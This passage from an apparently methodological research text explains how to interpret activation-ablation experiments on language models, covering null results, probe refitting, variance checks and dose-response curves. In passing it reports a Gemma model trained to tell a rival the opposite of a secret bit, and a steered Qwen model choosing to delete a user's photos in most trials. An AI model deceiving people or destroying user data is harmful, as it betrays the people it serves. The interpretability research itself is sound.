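In the invented example, the half dose moves the average behaviour prompt by 6 along v. If v were such a mixture, the activation would move by 6/√2, or about 4.2, along w, where it normally doesn't vary. The behaviour might then fall because of this unfamiliar value and not because the model had lost information it was using. Size-matched random controls wouldn't detect the problem, because they would hardly move the activation along w.

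Makelov and colleagues found such directions inside MLPs, where we should expect them. An MLP's hidden layer usually has several times as many dimensions as the residual stream it writes to, so many changes to the hidden layer have no effect on the output. They argue that directions in the residual stream are less prone to the problem. All later layers can read the residual stream, so a direction there is less likely to be completely disconnected.

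A researcher who suspects a dormant pathway can use gradients to find the part of v that affects the behaviour and then check whether behaviour prompts and neutral text differ along that part. If they don't, the ablation probably changed the behaviour by introducing an unusual value.

Researchers disagree about how to interpret the original examples. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue that the definition of an illusion is too broad because it can include even intuitive and desirable explanations. They attribute the cases found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions.

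More recent evidence for the role of training comes from *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026), which studied directions trained specifically so that patching them changes the output. Patching one such direction often has a larger effect than patching the entire activation that contains it. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, on a task about movie reviews, patching a single trained direction just before the output moved the answer three times as far as replacing the whole input.

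Tanyel and Ayvaz proved that, for small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts of an activation add up to the effect of the whole. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the remaining parts together have the opposite effect on the output. Training that rewards larger effects selects such parts. When they trained instead to match the effect of replacing the whole input, most of the excess disappeared.

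Differences of means and ordinary probes don't have this bias, because fitting them doesn't use the effect of the intervention. A direction trained to make a behaviour disappear under ablation might well have it. A useful reference for such a direction is the effect of replacing the whole activation with one from a similar prompt that doesn't elicit the behaviour. If ablating the direction lowers the behaviour further than this full swap does, the researcher shouldn't treat the excess as a measure of how much the model normally relies on that direction.

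## Reading the absence of a change

Suppose the half-dose ablation in the invented example had instead lowered the behaviour only from 60% to 58%. Of the 200 prompts, 15 stopped showing the behaviour and 11 started. The 95% interval for the change is about −7 to +3 points.

The interval excludes a fall of more than about 7 points, so it rules out anything like the 25-point fall in the original version of the example, but not a fall of 5 points. The ablation changed the outcome on 13% of prompts, so by the sample-size formula for capability tests, an 80% chance of excluding a 5-point fall would take 6.2 × 0.13/0.05², or about 320 prompts. Some published null results are more precise. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* found no clear effect in Llama-3.1-8B, with an interval that excluded any fall of more than 2 points.

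The limit of 7 points also applies only to an edit that removed half of the coefficient. If the effect were proportional to the dose, full ablation could lower the behaviour by up to 14 points. If the behaviour depends on a threshold, full ablation could lower it much more. Suppose that a later layer triggers the behaviour whenever the coefficient is above 3. On behaviour prompts, the coefficient has a mean of 12 and a standard deviation of 5, so about 96% of tokens exceed 3 if the distribution is normal. Half ablation reduces the mean to 6 and the standard deviation to 2.5, and about 88% of tokens still exceed 3. Full ablation would set every coefficient to zero and eliminate the behaviour. A null result at α = 0.5 therefore does not rule out that the behaviour depends entirely on the direction.

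The table lists the possible explanations for a missing effect in a sensible order for checking them.

| Explanation | Test |
|---|---|
| The edit did not run | Measure the coefficient immediately after the edit |
| The dose was too small | Repeat the ablation at higher doses, up to α = 1 |
| The direction carries little variance | Compare its energy with that of random directions at the same layer |
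| The information survives elsewhere | Train a new probe on the fully ablated activations |
| Other components compensate | Repeat the ablation with the suspected components held at their original outputs |
| The behaviour was absent at baseline | Measure how often it occurs without ablation |
| The sample was too small | Work out which effects the confidence interval excludes |
| The model does not use the direction | No single test: this becomes more likely as the other explanations fail |

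### Edits that miss their target

An edit can run without removing what the researcher meant to remove. In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) looked for a direction representing pain in 25 open-weight models and removed it in several ways. Removing it from the model's weights brought the component along it to zero at every layer, but some edits made while the model was running left part of that component in place. For example, removing a separately fitted direction at each layer reduced the measured component by only about 40%, so they put less trust in the null results from such edits.

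The probe and the edit may also act on different vectors without producing an error message. Jiang points out that a Mamba layer returns its output and the incoming residual stream separately, and that the stream after the layer is their sum. Code that saves only the incoming stream is one layer behind. The saved vector differed from the correct one by 31% in the middle of the model and by more than 90% at either end. In Pythia, a standard software option returns the last layer's activations after the final normalisation, but an ablation usually edits them before it.

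Differences in software can also hide or create an effect. The capitulation study avoided this by generating both sets of responses with the same code and changing only whether the edit was on.

### Directions that carry little variance

Even full ablation does very little if activations hardly vary along the direction. Training a probe can easily produce such a direction, because researchers often standardise activations first, dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation. To convert the probe's weights back to the original scale, they divide each weight by the same standard deviation. If one coordinate varies a hundred times less than another, this step increases its weight a hundredfold relative to the other's, so the direction may point mostly along coordinates that barely change.

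Jiang divides the energy of each probe direction by that of random directions at the same layer, and does not interpret the ablation if the ratio is below three. In a Mamba-130M model fine-tuned to track whether a string contains an odd or even number of 1s, the ratio averaged 1.0 and never exceeded 2.4. Ablating the probe direction reduced the model's above-chance accuracy by only 0.02%, but removing up to 256 directions that probes had found reduced it by 89%. The small effect of ablating one direction was therefore no evidence that the model didn't use the information.

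The threshold of three is a rule of thumb that applies only to null results, because if removing a low-energy direction changes the behaviour, that direction clearly matters. The target in the invented example passes easily, since its energy on behaviour prompts is 169, compared with 1 for a random direction.

### Refitting the probe

Jiang mainly asked whether ablating a probe's direction removes the information that the probe had found. The experiments used three artificial tasks. As the model processes a sequence, it tracks whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even (Parity), the order of three objects after a series of rearrangements (S₃), or how deeply brackets of two types are nested (Dyck-2).

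Jiang trained five kinds of four-layer network on each task: a transformer, two versions of Mamba, and two older recurrent designs (LSTM and GRU). Each had a width of 128, and Jiang repeated every training run with four random seeds. He also fine-tuned Mamba-130M and Pythia-160M on the three tasks, and Pythia-410M on brackets.

After ablating the probe's direction, Jiang trained a new probe on the altered activations at the same layer. For the transformer on brackets, probe accuracy was 1.000 both before and after the ablation. For Mamba on Parity, it went from 0.987 to 0.988. In 58 of the 60 small networks, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original. Accuracy also recovered with new probes when Jiang removed all the directions that the original probe had used to tell several classes apart.

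For example, suppose a model stores the same binary value y twice, so that h = (y, y), and the probe uses only the first number. Ablating the probe's direction leaves h' = (0, y). The old probe fails, but a new one can recover y from the second number. If the model uses the first number, its behaviour collapses even though the activations still contain y. If it uses the second, nothing changes, even though its behaviour depends on y.

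Jiang correctly concludes that the size of the drop doesn't show whether the model needed the information. Ablation can still support a narrower claim about the direction. If the behaviour collapses and the matched controls have no effect, the behaviour depended on the component along that direction. If full ablation changes nothing, the model can do without that component, though it may use another copy of the same information.

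Jiang also checked whether the large drops came from removing a lot of variance. In all 32 cases tested, ablating random directions matched to the probe's energy removed at most 0.004 of the model's above-chance accuracy. But some of these controls may have been too weak. Jiang drew 10,000 random directions and kept the 200 closest in energy to the probe, accepting matches outside the 20% band when too few fell within it. In most cases the probe direction had tens of times the energy of an average random direction, and few random draws come close.

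A refit check has to use full ablation. At any α below 1, the edit only shrinks the coefficient, so a new probe can compensate with a larger weight and will recover the information even if no other copy exists. Running the check at the half dose in the invented example would therefore not show whether other copies exist.

The choice of training examples also affects what a refit probe can detect. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, trained Gemma-2-9B on a game in which it tells an ally the true value of a secret bit and tells a rival the opposite. A probe trained to detect the true bit on ally trials alone ranked the rival trials almost perfectly backwards, scoring 0.006 where chance is 0.5. A probe trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000. On ally trials, the true bit always matches the answer the model should give, so the ally-only probe could have learned either. A refit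 check with similarly limited examples could be badly wrong about what information remains, so the new probe should be trained on the full range of prompts in the ablation experiment.

The prompts in Jayabahu's game stated the secret bit, and Jayabahu acknowledges that the probe may have detected a stored copy of the input. When the prompt states the information, a new probe will probably recover it after almost any ablation. Recovering it doesn't show that the model uses the copy, and the ablation alone can't show whether the model needed the information.

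### Erasing every direction a probe can find

If a new probe recovers the information, the researcher can turn to iterative nullspace projection, which keeps removing probe directions until no linear probe does better than chance. Jiang removed all the directions found in this way from the running model and compared the damage with that from removing the same number of random ones. The measure was the share of above-chance accuracy that the model lost:

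relative drop = (original accuracy − ablated accuracy)/(original accuracy − chance)

On Parity and S₃, removing a single direction lowered performance by between 0 and 4.9%. Removing the whole set of directions lowered it by 78 to 98% in nine of the ten combinations of task and network, while removing random sets of the same size lowered it by at most 3.9%. A researcher who removed only one direction might have concluded that these networks didn't use information they almost entirely depended on. The contrast may be smaller than this, because an appendix gives single-direction drops on Parity of 19% for Mamba and 32% for the transformer, which don't fit the range in the main text.

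| Task and model | Directions removed | Drop, probes' directions | Drop, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, small transformer | About 96 of 128 | 95% | 0.1% |
| Parity, small Mamba | About 72 of 128 | 46% | 0% |
| Brackets, small transformer | 32 of 128 | 83% | 4% |
| Brackets, small transformer | 100 of 128 | 93% | 59% |
| Parity, Pythia-160M | Up to 256 of 768 | 71% | 2% |
| Brackets, Pythia-160M | 256 of 768 | 92% | 42% |

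Removing enough directions does harm whichever ones they are. On brackets, every small network reached Jiang's limit of 100 directions before the probes fell to chance, and removing 100 random directions caused losses of 31 to 64%. The comparison is more useful at 32 directions, where the transformer and both versions of Mamba lost 56 to 83%, compared with less than 4% for random directions. The evidence is weaker for the LSTM and GRU, which lost 28 and 14% when the 32 directions were random.

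The erasure was also often incomplete. Only 4 of 16 fine-tuned runs reached chance within the limit of 256 directions. In Pythia-160M, a new probe could still identify the bracket depth with 42% accuracy, where chance is 9%. Jiang therefore treats the drops in these models as lower bounds on the effect of complete erasure. The results also varied widely between seeds. The standard deviation was 40 points for the small Mamba's 46% drop on Parity and 35 points for Pythia's 71% drop.

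The large drops on Parity and S₃ are also less surprising than they look, because Jiang made nearly all of these removals at the last of the four layers, after which little remains except normalisation and the output step. If the output step is linear, as it usually is, it can hardly produce the right answer when no linear probe can recover that answer from the activations. The bracket results come from earlier layers, so they are better evidence that the rest of the network depended on the information.

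In one Mamba run on Parity, a new probe scored 0.514 after 23 directions were removed, where chance is 0.5, yet the network still solved the task. This was the only completed erasure in the small networks that had no effect. The network must still have represented the parity at that point, perhaps in a nonlinear form that a linear probe can't detect. So even when complete linear erasure has no effect, that doesn't prove the model works without the information.

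### When there was no behaviour to remove

Tagliabue and colleagues found their pain direction by averaging activations over sentences about painful situations and subtracting the average over sentences about fear, anger and other controls. Adding the direction to the activations made all 25 models express distress in reply to neutral prompts, often by describing themselves as worthless or failures. They then removed the direction and gave the models 100 conversations in which a user insulted, manipulated or repeatedly rejected them. These conversations were of the five kinds that had produced the highest readings along the direction.

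In 24 of the 25 models, removing the direction made essentially no difference to the replies. But the original models had shown no distress that the ablation could remove. They mostly agreed with the user or said that AI has no human feelings. Tagliabue and colleagues therefore conclude only that removing the direction doesn't change this baseline, and they note that the direction might influence something the models don't express in text.

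Another of their experiments shows the same problem. They had Qwen2.5-32B choose between two buttons after conversations like these. With no vector added, it chose the button that would delete the user's photos in 0 of 560 trials, so no ablation could lower that rate. Testing necessity would require prompts on which the models express distress or make harmful choices.

The exception was Gemma 2 2B, the smallest chat model tested, which began to treat some hostile messages as jokes. It never did this in 100 replies before the ablation. Removing a version of the direction fitted to templated sentences produced 6 such replies, removing a version fitted to more natural sentences produced 17, and removing both produced 26. Removing directions for fear or negative emotion produced none, which is better evidence of specificity than the random control, which also produced none. Still, only one of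 25 models responded this way, so the result needs testing on new prompts.

Low variance along the pain direction may also have contributed to the null results. Tagliabue and colleagues had removed the direction's overlap with the main directions along which the control sentences varied, to make it more specific to pain. Comparing the activations' energy along the pain direction with their energy along random directions would show whether enough was left for ablation to have an effect.

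### When a harmless dose is too weak

In the invented example, α = 0.5 was the largest dose that stayed within the harmlessness margin at the forced size, but it left half of the coefficient in place. A dose low enough to be harmless may be too low to test necessity, so if the behaviour doesn't change at that dose, the result is inconclusive.

General damage is mainly a problem for positive results, though, because it can easily make a behaviour disappear but rarely preserves one. Full ablation is therefore still informative, even though it failed the forced-size check. If the behaviour stays near 60% at α = 1, possible damage is only a weak reason to doubt the null result. The exception is damage that happens to raise the behaviour by about as much as removing the direction lowers it. Controls matched in size at α = 1 could reveal such damage, because they would probably raise the behaviour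 too.

Testing several doses gives a dose-response curve. If the curve stays flat up to full ablation and the intervals are narrow, the behaviour probably doesn't depend on the component along that direction. If the behaviour starts to fall only above α = 0.5, there may be a threshold. The researcher then needs matched controls at each dose to distinguish a specific effect from general damage.

Steering experiments show that testing a single strength can mislead. When Tagliabue and colleagues added the pain direction to a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B, in 75% of trials it chose to delete the user's photos rather than flip a switch connected to nothing. At half that strength, most choices in the button task stayed within a few points of the unsteered model's, so a test at only that strength would have found almost no effect. At one and a half times the original strength, the choices depended heavily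 on which button came first.

A positive control is an intervention already known to work. In a chat model, this could be ablating the refusal direction at the same layers and size as the target edit, if earlier work has shown that this reduces refusals in that model. If refusals don't fall, the null result for the target means little. If they do fall, the code works and an edit of that size can change behaviour, but the behaviour under study may still be harder to change than refusal.

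*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) uses positive controls to measure the sensitivity of an ablation test. The study removed sparse-autoencoder features from two Pythia models, one at a time. Each feature was associated with a particular next token, and it passed the test if removing it raised the loss for that token significantly more than for other tokens. Of these features, 45% passed, compared with 0.5% of controls that were active about as often. The other 55% may not affect the prediction of their tokens, or the test may be too insensitive to detect their effects. The share that passed ranged from 24% to 58% across the four combinations of model and layer, which could reflect differences in the features or in the test's sensitivity.

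A positive control on the behaviour itself is better, such as replacing the whole activation at a layer with its value from a similar prompt that doesn't elicit the behaviour. If this changes nothing, ablating one direction at that layer was unlikely to change anything either. If it does change the behaviour, the layer matters and the null result applies more narrowly to the direction. In Mamba-130M on Parity, Jiang found that replacing the layer-22 activation at a single position recovered 97.5% of the difference between the model's outputs on two inputs, but ablating the probe's direction had no clear effect at any layer.

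The researcher can also remove a wider subspace, such as the directions found by iterative nullspace projection, but this needs its own neutral-text check and matched control. Matching the control's rank alone is not enough. In Jiang's small networks, 100 random dimensions out of 128 hold 78% of the activation's squared length on average, so a control of equal rank is a large edit. In the invented model, 32 random dimensions out of 4,096 would hold only 0.8%, less than the 4.1% held by the target direction alone. None of these steps would help if the behaviour were absent at baseline. Tagliabue and colleagues also removed a wider pain subspace, and the replies still didn't change in 24 of the models.

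### A missing effect in the random arm

The same caution applies when ablating the target direction changes the behaviour and ablating a random direction doesn't. A plain random ablation usually makes a much smaller edit than the target ablation. When it does, its lack of effect shows only that a small edit doesn't change the behaviour, and the target's effect could still come from the size of its edit.

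Davide and Collovà found 11 corrections under the target ablation and none under the random one. An exact McNemar test gave p = 0.001, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But a significant difference between the two arms doesn't show what a random edit as large as the target's would have done.

In Jalal-Kamali's study, ablating a random direction changed whether the model asked a clarifying question on only four prompts in one run and none in the other. That edit was probably tiny, so the result shows only that small changes to the activations leave the behaviour mostly intact.
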